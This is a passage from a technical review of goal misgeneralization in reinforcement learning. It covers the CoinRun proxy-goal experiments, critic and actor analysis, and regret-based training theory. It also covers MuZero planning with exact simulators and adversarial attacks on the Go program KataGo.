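In the basic experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the end. They then tested it on levels with the coin placed at random.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it when it happens to lie on the agent's path. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have retained a weak influence on its behaviour. Shah and colleagues found no such influence. They trained ten agents from different random starting points, tested each on 1,000 episodes, and obtained nearly the same average reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. Unlike Langosco and colleagues' agents, these had a memory, and they were trained with a different algorithm, so the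 two results don't necessarily conflict.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When they did this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, the agents ran past the coin far less often in the test. Larger percentages reduced this error further. Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agents then also found coins in the rest of the level.

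The 2% result shows that the network and training method could learn to pursue the coin. It is weaker evidence about competence under the new conditions. Langosco and colleagues counted an agent as misgeneralizing if it missed the coin and reached the end of a test level, but they measured deaths and getting stuck on the training levels, so their comparison doesn't show how often an agent died in levels where the coin had been moved.

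### What the critic's output means

To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. On average, the critic's output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference at any stage. They concluded that the critic had also misgeneralized, assigning high value to the end of the level instead of the coin.

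But a critic predicts reward under the current policy, so whether it was wrong depends on the kind of image:

- At the end of a level with no coin, there is no reward left to collect nearby. The correct output is close to 0 unless the actor turns back and finds a coin elsewhere. A high output is an error.
- In the middle of a level with a visible coin, the correct output depends on the actor. If it usually ignores the coin, the correct output is low, because no second coin awaits it at the end.
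- In the middle of a level with no visible coin, the correct output is high if the coin is still ahead. It is near 0 if the agent has already run past the coin and won't return.

The critic couldn't always distinguish the two possibilities in the last case. It received one image at a time and had no memory, so identical images could have different correct values.

The strongest evidence against the critic is therefore its high output at the ends of levels without a coin there. Its lack of response to coins in the middle of a level is harder to interpret. A critic that had learned the intended goal would give a higher output when a coin appeared there, but an accurate critic of an actor that ignores coins would not. If the images without a coin came from levels where the coin was still ahead, an accurate critic would even give a lower output when the coin appeared early. Comparing each output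 with the average reward that the same actor collected from that point would show whether the critic was accurate.

Langosco and colleagues also calculated which pixels most affected the critic's output. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, and enemies and saws sometimes mattered too. The researchers caution that the coin might still have had some influence. This method measures sensitivity to small changes in an image, not the effect of removing a whole object.

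### Did the actor and critic learn different proxies?

In a further experiment, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's output peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, and fell after the agent passed through. They argue that an actor following the critic's values would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, and they call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

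The result is convincing evidence that the actor was not seeking the wall, since an agent that was should not walk through it every time. The experiment doesn't show whether the actor was trying to get as far right as possible or had learned to press "right" unless an obstacle required something else, because either would take it through the wall.

The critic's result is less clear. Training episodes ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so the critic had never received an image from the other side. Langosco and colleagues suggest that its output fell there because the wall was now behind the agent. But the unfamiliar images may also explain the fall, since a network's output on such images can move towards middling values without representing a preference for any place. Putting an end wall in the middle of otherwise familiar levels would better test whether the wall itself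 raises the output.

Since a PPO actor doesn't use the critic's output to choose actions, the two can be consistent throughout training and conflict beyond the wall, where neither had training data. The experiments show that their outputs generalized differently. They give weaker evidence that the critic had its own goal, or that the actor first adopted the critic's proxy and then distorted it.

### How the critic's error can reach a PPO actor

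The critic has a large effect on the actor during training. Langosco and colleagues set λ, which controls how PPO estimates an action's advantage, to 0.95. PPO then combines estimates that use real rewards for one step, two steps and so on before relying on the critic. If the coin is n steps away, the estimates that include its reward have a combined weight of

$$0.95^{\,n-1}.$$

At 20 steps, that is about 38%. At 100 steps, it is about 0.6%, so nearly all the information about the coin comes from the critic.

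This doesn't mean that the critic's wrong proxy caused the actor's wrong goal. In the basic CoinRun training levels, a critic based on the distance to the coin and one based on the distance to the wall produce the same outputs, and therefore the same advantages and the same updates to an actor with its own network. Replacing the wall critic with the coin critic during training would not change those updates, so the actor could still learn to run right. Langosco and colleagues similarly note that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value function.

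A critic could still matter in two ways. It may be inaccurate even on the training levels, especially early in training, and so favour the wrong actions. It can also affect the actor through their shared image network, because training the critic to recognize the end of a level could make the wall easier for the actor to use as well.

In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) explained why this sharing can be harmful. Two game levels may require the same action at the start but differ in length, which gives them different values. To predict those values, the critic needs details that identify each level, such as the background. The actor doesn't need these details, and if it receives them through a shared network, it may rely on them and fail in new levels. Raileanu and Fergus used separate networks, with the actor's network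 also learning to predict advantages, and improved performance on unseen levels of Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun.

Their tests used new levels of the usual kind, in which the goal and its proxy still coincided. Separate networks would stop the critic from shaping the actor's features, but an actor trained only on levels with the coin at the end could still learn to go right. Langosco and colleagues didn't compare shared and separate networks, so their experiments can't show how much sharing contributed.

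The critic's proxy directly affects the actor's training when some levels have the coin elsewhere. Suppose the agent stands beside such a coin and a wall-based critic outputs 8.5 there and 8.6 slightly closer to the wall. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, so the one-step surprise is 10 − 8.5 = 1.5. If the agent runs past the coin towards the wall, the surprise is 0.999 × 8.6 − 8.5, or about 0.09, so even this mistake gets a slightly positive signal. But the agent finds no coin at the end, and training lowers the critic's output there. Once the lower values spread back through the level, running past the coin gets a negative signal. This could partly explain why a few randomized levels have such a large effect, although Langosco and colleagues didn't measure it.

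### How often training must separate the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how many "distinguishing" levels an agent needs. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy can do badly on the true goal there. In a non-distinguishing level, such as a CoinRun level with the coin at the end, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.

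Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward. If total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can lose at most α on average. This policy is acceptable if training accepts any policy within ε of the best average and α is no larger than ε. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, an agent could fail completely on 1% of levels and still count as well trained. If a share β of deployment levels is distinguishing, and some proxy-optimal policy loses more than C on each of them, an acceptable policy can lose more than βC on average in deployment. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not which acceptable policy a network will learn.

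Monster Gridworld illustrates the same point. An agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. Taking a shield never earned a reward, so the training data contained evidence against valuing shields for themselves. But valuing shields too much reduced the agent's reward only slightly in such short episodes. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200.

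The second theorem replaces average reward with worst-case regret. For a policy π in a level θ, regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

the best achievable expected return minus the policy's own. An adversary chooses the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and training seeks the policy that minimizes this maximum. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can choose levels with the coin elsewhere, however rare they were originally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax solution loses at most ε in deployment. The reasoning is simple if the policy can observe the whole level: some policy is then optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0, and a policy within ε of it can lose no more than ε anywhere. When the agent sees only part of the level, the bound must allow for regret that no policy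 could avoid.

This guarantee requires that the training system can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Neither the theorem nor its proof depends on PPO, so the result also applies to a policy learned with a world model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention world models as a possible source of varied training situations. However, relying on a learned reward model in those situations would be risky, because it would have to be correct exactly where its training data left the reward undecided. If it predicted reward at the wall, it would reinforce the proxy.

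The experiments used three grid worlds. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested only on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training needed about 10% to avoid goal misgeneralization in the corner task and in Keys and Chests, but only about 1% in the dish task. Below these thresholds, agents still earned high returns on the proxy goal, so they hadn't simply become incompetent. The 2% that worked well in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

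Two methods approximated the adversary. Robust prioritized level replay keeps levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to those levels. In the corner task, both methods prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. ACCEL did best when it could calculate the highest possible return exactly, preventing misgeneralization in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. With no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only when its changes could create some.

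Exact calculation is rarely possible outside small grid worlds. A more practical estimate subtracts the agent's recent return from the highest return it has ever achieved in that level. If the agent has never reached the reward in a level, both returns are low, so the level appears to offer little to learn. This happened in Keys and Chests, where the agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance in the distinguishing levels, and ACCEL with the practical estimate performed worse than ordinary training. The theorem's protection thus depends on detecting that the agent could have earned a higher return, which is hardest when it has never done so.

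Another approach, concept extrapolation, tries to avoid the need for new rewards by extending features that an agent learned in training to new environments. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent based on this method solves the moved-coin task without reward information from the new levels. The paper comes from Aligned AI, a company that develops the method, so an independent replication would carry more weight. A related family of methods trains several models that fit the same data differently, then selects one. For CoinRun, one model might respond to the coin and another to the wall. Both models fit the original data, so choosing between them requires some other information or assumption.

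### Which proxy an agent learns

In Langosco and colleagues' second maze experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem, which matched the original goal's colour, in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to it. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* started from the same code and settings and found that about 1 in 500 agents learned to solve the task in unusual ways, so a test on a handful of agents would probably miss them.

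Brown and Young found the opposite tendency, as shape usually influenced their agents more than colour. Their agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and reaching the goal added 1. Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one goal each, then trained copies of all twelve on each of eight second goals. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis.

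For the tests, they placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The 24 test objects included a colour and two shapes that had never served as goals, and formed 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes per pair. Brown and Young then gave every object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over B as

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

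A score difference of 1 means the agent should choose the higher-scoring object about 73% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time.

This accuracy is good evidence of consistent behaviour, because an agent could have gone to one object in some pairs and behaved erratically in others. It doesn't show that the agent represents a ranking internally. The measure also counts only which object the agent chose more often, so correctly predicting a 51 to 49 split counts as much as predicting 99 to 1. Many test pairs contained neither training goal, so the agent had no intended choice to get wrong. Those pairs show how goals generalize, but they don't test goal misgeneralization.

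Features of the first goal kept some of their value after an agent trained on the second goal, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened its value and the agent learned less about what was new in the second goal. For instance, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring could rely on red and learn little about rings. The order of the two stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

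Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It represents these preferences with a few numbers and simulates how reward would change them at each stage. They report that the model fits agents from many training sequences well, including types of sequence they hadn't used to fit it. Dorn, Alex and Krueger are less optimistic about prediction in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*. In a simple environment, they found that agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals and that the choice between them was often inexplicable. They suggest that subtle features of the environment may determine it.

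These are all measurements of behaviour, so they can't show which part of the agent holds the persistent goal. Brown and Young continued training from a complete agent, so old image features, action tendencies and, during the second stage, critic values could all have contributed to the goal's persistence.

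## Experiments that replace the learned dynamics with exact ones

Video games, board games and simulated robots run on code that computes the true next state, so a researcher can let an agent plan with that code instead of its learned dynamics model. If the agent still fails in the same way, some other part that it still uses must be enough to produce the failure: the encoder, the critic, the policy prior or, if it was not also replaced, the reward model.

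If the failure disappears, we can conclude less, because the critic may still be wrong. Suppose the corridor agent has two faults. Its critic assigns higher values to cells nearer the wall, and its dynamics model moves the coin from cell 2 to cell 10 after one imagined step. With H = 2, going right scores 5.90 and going left scores 3.87, so the agent goes right. Exact dynamics raise the score for going left to 9.00, and the agent takes the coin. The critic has not changed, so the agent would still run to the wall if the coin lay beyond its planning horizon.

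MuZero's dynamics function outputs both the next state and the reward, so replacing it with a simulator normally replaces the learned reward model too. If the replacement happens after training, the policy prior and the critic have already learned from searches that used the learned dynamics model, so a wrong goal that began in that model could persist in either of them.

Goal misgeneralization does not require a faulty dynamics model. The CoinRun agent was trained with PPO on the real game, where every transition was exact, and it still ran past the coin. It is still unclear how much a learned model worsens or masks the problem in agents that plan.

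### A simulator inside a trained MuZero

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, the small maze game Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9x9 Go, and the simulated control tasks Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid.

They first measured when search matters, on a scale where an untrained agent scores 0 and the full MuZero scores 100. An agent that looked only one step ahead in training and used only its policy at test time reached a median of 46.7. Deep search raised this to 68.5 when used only to compute learning targets, 66.7 when used only to choose actions during training, and 90.3 when used for both. Search at test time supplied the rest, mostly in two tasks. Without it, agents scored 32.6 in Acrobot and 55.5 in Go, but between 87.7 and 100.3 in the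 other six tasks. Most of the benefit of planning therefore came from its effect on the policy and critic during training.

Hamrick and colleagues then took trained agents in seven of the tasks, leaving out Go, and varied only the search. Agents that searched with the learned model scored 7.4 percentage points higher than agents that didn't search. With 625 simulations per move instead of the usual 10 to 50, the median score was 4.7 points lower, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulate along deeper paths.

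When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator, scores rose by a median of only about 2 points over ordinary MuZero. The gain was much larger in Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. But the simulator also gave the search access to information that the agent could not observe, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. The researchers warn that such gains may overestimate what a realistic model could achieve.

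The same leak would be a greater problem in a test of goal misgeneralization. If an agent's encoder has discarded information about the coin, a simulator that tracks the coin's position and returns the true reward gives the planner the missing information. The agent might then take the coin, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that its learned dynamics model had caused the earlier failure.

The 2-point gain is weak evidence about the agents' goals. The agents faced the conditions they had trained for, and in most tasks their policies did nearly as well without search as with it, so a better model had little to correct. The result shows that the learned model was good enough for familiar situations, but not that it would remain so after a distribution shift.

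### Search that relies on the critic alone

MuZero's normal search concentrates on actions to which the policy prior assigns high probability. Hamrick and colleagues replaced it with a breadth-first search that ignored the policy prior and tried every action at one depth before going deeper. It kept the highest value found along each branch instead of the average, and chose the action with the highest value instead of the one with the most visits. When the simulator supplied the next states and rewards, the critic and the encoder that feeds it were the only learned functions that affected the choice of action.

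Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, whether the agent used the learned model or the simulator. In Sokoban, an agent has five actions, so five simulations give it one critic estimate per action. Agents that took the action with the highest estimate did much worse than agents that followed the policy prior.

Hamrick and colleagues attribute this collapse to the critic, whose errors they think are larger after actions that the policy rarely takes. The dynamics were exact, so they cannot be the cause. Even small errors in the critic could matter, because the discount factor in Sokoban was 0.99. A pointless move, followed by the move that undoes it, delays later rewards by two steps and lowers their value by about 2%. If the critic's output is 3% too high after the pointless move, the search ranks that move above the best one.

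This is good evidence that the critic could not rank actions by itself, but weaker evidence about where its errors lie. Hamrick and colleagues removed the policy prior and, at the same time, switched from taking the average value to taking the highest, which favours overestimates wherever they occur. They also report scores without describing what the failing agents did. The scores do not show whether the agents pushed boxes to no purpose, which would be a capability failure, or headed steadily for a place the critic wrongly valued, like the corridor agent that walks to the wall at H = 1.

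Hamrick and colleagues note that if MuZero's search has a fixed maximum depth, its result approaches that of breadth-first search as the number of simulations grows. More search therefore shifts influence from the policy prior to the critic. This shift would help an agent whose prior favours the wall and whose critic favours the coin, but would harm one with these preferences reversed.

### New mazes with an exact model

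Hamrick and colleagues came closest to testing under distribution shift in Minipacman, where the player eats food in a maze and avoids ghosts. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 procedurally generated mazes, then tested them on new mazes from the same generator and on the game's standard maze, which was designed by hand to resemble the one in Ms. Pacman.

Search with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then scores fell sharply. Search with the simulator improved them somewhat more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, and scores began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. But performance levelled off far below that of agents trained on the kind of maze used in the test.

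The dynamics model cannot account for this remaining gap. Too little search is also an unlikely explanation, since scores eventually fell when the agents searched more. That leaves the policy prior, the critic and their shared encoder, none of which had learned enough from the training mazes. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that an exact model does not make up for a policy and critic that fail to generalize, and that it is unclear whether an agent needs a model when both generalize well.

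However, the new mazes did not separate an intended goal from a proxy. A low score could come from an agent that got lost, ran into ghosts or skilfully visited the wrong places. The experiment shows that a large generalization failure can remain even with exact dynamics, but it doesn't identify the type of failure.

The theory of value equivalence raises the question of whether the results would change if the model had to represent what the agent sees. Hamrick and colleagues retrained MuZero on five tasks with an extra loss for reconstructing observations. The agent usually started improving sooner, and the model became slightly more accurate, but the benefits of search followed the same pattern as before. They used this variant only to compare search during training with search at test time. It is still untested whether reconstruction would help in new mazes, or would keep a coin in the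 model's representation when the reward model doesn't need it.

### Where MuZero's learned model goes wrong

He and colleagues examined the learned model itself. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They took states that the agents visited and listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, or four in the other tasks. For each sequence of h actions, they compared the real rewards r with the model's predictions r̂:

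$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|.$$

In all three tasks, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. The trend seemed to strengthen over training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became less varied. Even for the agent's own behaviour, predictions became less accurate over longer horizons.

He and colleagues also used models from early in training to predict the rewards of the same agent's later policies. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. These errors limit what planning can achieve, because a planner won't favor a better course of action unless the model predicts that it will earn more.

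These measurements do not involve the critic, so they test the world model separately from it. They do not isolate the dynamics model, because a wrong total can come from an encoder that omitted information, a wrong imagined state, or a wrong reward for a correct state.

The next experiment tested how well the learned model supports planning. He and colleagues removed the critic from the search and estimated the value at the end of each imagined path with random rollouts, which continue the path with random actions and add up the rewards the model predicts. To limit computation, they capped the planning horizon at 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They ran the search with the learned model and with the exact one, each with and without the policy prior.

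Without the policy prior, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some degree in Cart Pole, but much less well than planning with the exact model. With the prior, planning with the learned model could beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though planning with the exact model improved on the prior far more. In Breakout, even the largest searches with the learned model did no better than the prior.

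Besides saving time, the policy prior keeps the search among actions that the agent often takes, where the model has had the most data. He and colleagues found that in Cart Pole agents early in training, the model's errors were smaller along paths guided by the prior than along unguided ones.

Under a distribution shift, this protection could preserve a wrong goal. An agent trained in the corridor has a prior that strongly favours going right. If the coin now lies to the left, the prior steers the search away from it. Removing the prior would let the search consider going left, but the model was trained on few steps in that direction and may predict them badly. He et al. did not test this situation, and their three tasks had no separate proxy goal.

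### Why the two studies point to different parts

Hamrick and colleagues found that an exact model adds little and that critic errors can ruin a search, while He and colleagues found that errors in the learned model severely limit planning. The results are compatible because the experiments left different learned parts in place.

| Experiment | Dynamics and reward | Value estimates | Policy prior | Result |
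|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and colleagues, normal search | exact | learned critic | kept | median gain of about 2 points |
| Hamrick and colleagues, breadth-first search | exact | learned critic | removed | collapse |
| He and colleagues, guided search | learned | random rollouts | kept | beats the prior alone in two of three tasks |
| He and colleagues, unguided search | learned | random rollouts | removed | fails in two of three tasks |
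| He and colleagues, search with the exact model | exact | random rollouts | kept or removed | better than the learned model |

In an ordinary MuZero, the critic estimates the return beyond the end of each imagined path. The model needs to be accurate only up to that point, and mainly for the actions the prior favours, which it predicts best. Replacing it with an exact model therefore corrects little and leaves the critic's errors in place. When random rollouts replace the critic, the model has to predict long runs of random actions, where its errors are largest, so an exact model helps a great deal. The critic's errors cannot affect the results because the search does not use it.

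Each experiment could reveal flaws only in the parts it retained. He and colleagues showed how little their models could support without help, but not how much this weakness harms an ordinary MuZero, which has that help. Conversely, a small gain from using a simulator doesn't show that the learned model is accurate in general, because the critic and prior may keep the search from depending on the model's weak points.

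Other differences also make the numbers hard to compare. The studies had no task in common, and He and colleagues followed their agents throughout training, whereas Hamrick and colleagues swapped in the exact model only at the end. He and colleagues suggest that planning can add little to a policy that has already converged on the best behaviour. Random rollouts also give crude estimates, even with an exact model, because they measure how well random play would do from a given state. A lander that fires its engines at random will usually crash from good positions as well as bad ones.

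The informative comparison for goal misgeneralization would replace the critic alone, the model alone, and both together, in levels where the intended goal and the proxy require different behavior. Neither study included such levels.

### Exact dynamics during training

To test whether Dreamer's learned dynamics caused it to learn a wrong goal, a researcher would have to supply exact dynamics during training, because Dreamer doesn't plan. Several studies have trained other actor-critic agents with exact dynamics, but only to measure how fast the agents learn.

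*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced the learned dynamics with the environment's simulator in methods that predict a few steps ahead to improve either the critic's targets or the signal that trains the actor. For the critic's targets, the learned model did about as well as the simulator in most cases, and a model-free method performed comparably. For the actor, longer predicted sequences could slow learning, even though every transition was exact. The extended study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024), found the same diminishing returns in tasks with discrete states and actions, and changing the discount factor did not remove them.

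*Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) tested a perfect model in MBPO, a method that trains a standard actor-critic algorithm called SAC on short sequences generated by a model. In six simulated control tasks, MBPO with a perfect model learned in some cases where MBPO with a learned model had failed completely. In four of the six, however, it did not consistently learn faster than SAC with no model. For MBPO, this casts doubt on a choice made in the 2023 study, which left out methods that use a model to generate extra training data on the grounds that a perfect model would obviously help them. The experiment kept MBPO's other settings unchanged, and settings chosen for a perfect model might have done better.

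These results suggest that actors and critics have difficulties that perfect imagined experience does not remove. They are not direct evidence about which goal an agent learns, because each agent was tested on the task it was trained on. In CoinRun, a perfect simulator of the training levels would still put the coin beside the wall in every imagined sequence, so a Dreamer agent trained in it would probably get no more evidence for preferring the coin than PPO got from the real game.

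### Go programs that plan with exact rules

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, offers a test without replacing a learned model, because its dynamics are already exact. It uses a similar tree search but gets every next position and the final result from the rules of the game, so it learns only a policy and a critic.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found many states in which AlphaZero's policy and critic contradict each other. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives an example in which the policy picks a winning move while the critic predicts a loss. It also compares the critic's output with the true value of every legal state. The critic's errors were largest in states rarely or never visited during training. This supports Hamrick and colleagues' explanation of the breadth-first collapse.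 AlphaZero uses exact dynamics even during training, so learned dynamics could not have contributed to these errors.

The most striking failures come from KataGo, a much stronger program of the AlphaZero type. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents, called adversaries, solely to beat it. Each adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's weights. The adversaries play badly enough that human amateurs beat them.

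The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. That result does not test exact dynamics, because KataGo uses the rules to look ahead only when it searches. When Wang and colleagues then prohibited early passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary found a weakness that search did not remove. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. At 4,096 visits per move (a measure of the amount of search, like simulations in MuZero), KataGo is far stronger than the best human players, but this "cyclic" attack beat it in 97.3% of games. More search lowered the adversary's win rate to 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, a setting that can take more than an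 hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The best clue to the cause is that KataGo's critic typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of a losing game. The prediction often reversed only one move before the capture.

MuZero's selection formula suggests how a search with exact rules can miss a capture for so long. Suppose the policy prior gives the crucial move a probability of 0.01. The formula's factor c grows with the number of visits, from about 1.25 in small searches to about 7.5 at ten million visits. At the root of the larger search, the exploration term for the move is 7.5 × 0.01 × √10,000,000, or about 237, so the search is certain to try it. Several moves deeper, at a position with 49 visits, the term is only 0.09. If the critic also rates the ring as safe, the formula gives little weight to the line that leads to its capture. KataGo's formula differs in its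 details, but its search also depends on the policy and critic to choose which moves to explore.

### What retraining changed

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the same attack.

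Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on such positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, because KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches, might have caused the weakness.

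Every defence made attacks harder, but none stopped them. The table lists some of the results. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation where several of the researchers worked.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% |
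| KataGo, May 2023, retrained | cyclic, adapted | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained | cyclic, adapted | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained | cyclic, adapted | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained | cyclic, adapted | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, retrained | cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
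| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic, adapted | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. This attack weakens as KataGo searches more. The newly trained cyclic attack on the program that had been through nine rounds of adversarial training also weakens, and it almost stopped working as search increased from 512 to 4,096 visits. Extra search with exact rules can therefore compensate for some errors in the policy and critic, but not reliably.

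The defended programs had learned to resist particular versions of the attack. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but remained vulnerable to rings of a different size or with different stones inside them. These differences are minor to a human player. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because an agent that always plays a copy of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

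### Why these failures are not in the dynamics

KataGo uses the rules of Go to compute the result of every move it considers during search and to decide who has won, so it has no learned dynamics or reward model that could be wrong. Its errors must come from the policy and critic, the network they share, or a search too small to make up for their mistakes.

The next position a player faces depends on the opponent's reply as well as on the rules. Wang and colleagues explain that in self-play, an agent uses its own policy to model those replies. KataGo's search may therefore explore an adversary's strange moves too little. Such an error in predicting what happens next would come from KataGo's policy, though in another agent it might come from the dynamics model.

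KataGo's failures look more like capability failures than wrong goals. It was rewarded for winning, and its losses don't serve any other purpose that researchers have identified. When it leaves the ring of stones undefended, its critic predicts a win with near certainty. The simplest explanation is that it is still playing to win and has misjudged whether the stones are safe. The CoinRun agent differs because running to the end of the level takes skill and achieves a recognizable outcome.

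The case isn't a typical capability failure, though. KataGo plays at a superhuman level until the blunder, and a small amount of training is enough to stop a given adversary. KataGo was therefore capable of winning those games by Shah and colleagues' provisional test, which is whether a little further tuning would produce the intended behaviour. But goal misgeneralization also requires evidence of a rival goal, and that is missing. It might be evidence of one if KataGo built rings against ordinary opponents even when doing so made it lose, but Wang and colleagues describe an adversary that has to coax KataGo into forming the ring.

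## How Dreamer, TD-MPC and MuZero behave under conditions unseen in training

KataGo plans with the exact rules of Go, so learned dynamics could not have caused its failures. Dreamer, TD-MPC and MuZero learn all their parts, and any of those parts could cause a failure in a new situation. Most tests of these agents report only a score or a success rate, which doesn't distinguish an agent that acts incompetently from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. An agent with the wrong goal can also score well if that goal and the intended one call for the same behaviour throughout the test.

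### MuZero on new game levels

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) trained MuZero on all 16 Procgen games, including CoinRun. In each game, the agent trained on 500 levels for 30 million frames and then played new levels from the same generator. With scores rescaled so that 0 and 1 correspond to a published minimum and maximum for each game, MuZero averaged 0.72 on the training levels and 0.50 on the new ones.

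The control agent for measuring the world model's contribution had the same network and store of past experience as MuZero, but no planner. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. It averaged 0.36 on new levels, and 0.45 when it also had to learn a five-step model that it didn't use to choose actions. About two thirds of MuZero's advantage over Q-learning therefore came from learning a model, probably because this gave the encoder better features. The rest came with MuZero's planning and the way planning trains its policy and critic.

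Anand and colleagues then gave MuZero extra self-supervised training tasks, which need no reward. The tasks were to reconstruct the screen image from the internal state, to pick out the encoding of the true future image from encodings of other images (a contrastive task), and to predict the encoder's own future output. All three improved average performance on new levels.

| Agent | All games, new levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels |
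|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Q-learning with a five-step model | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| MuZero | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| MuZero with the contrastive task | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

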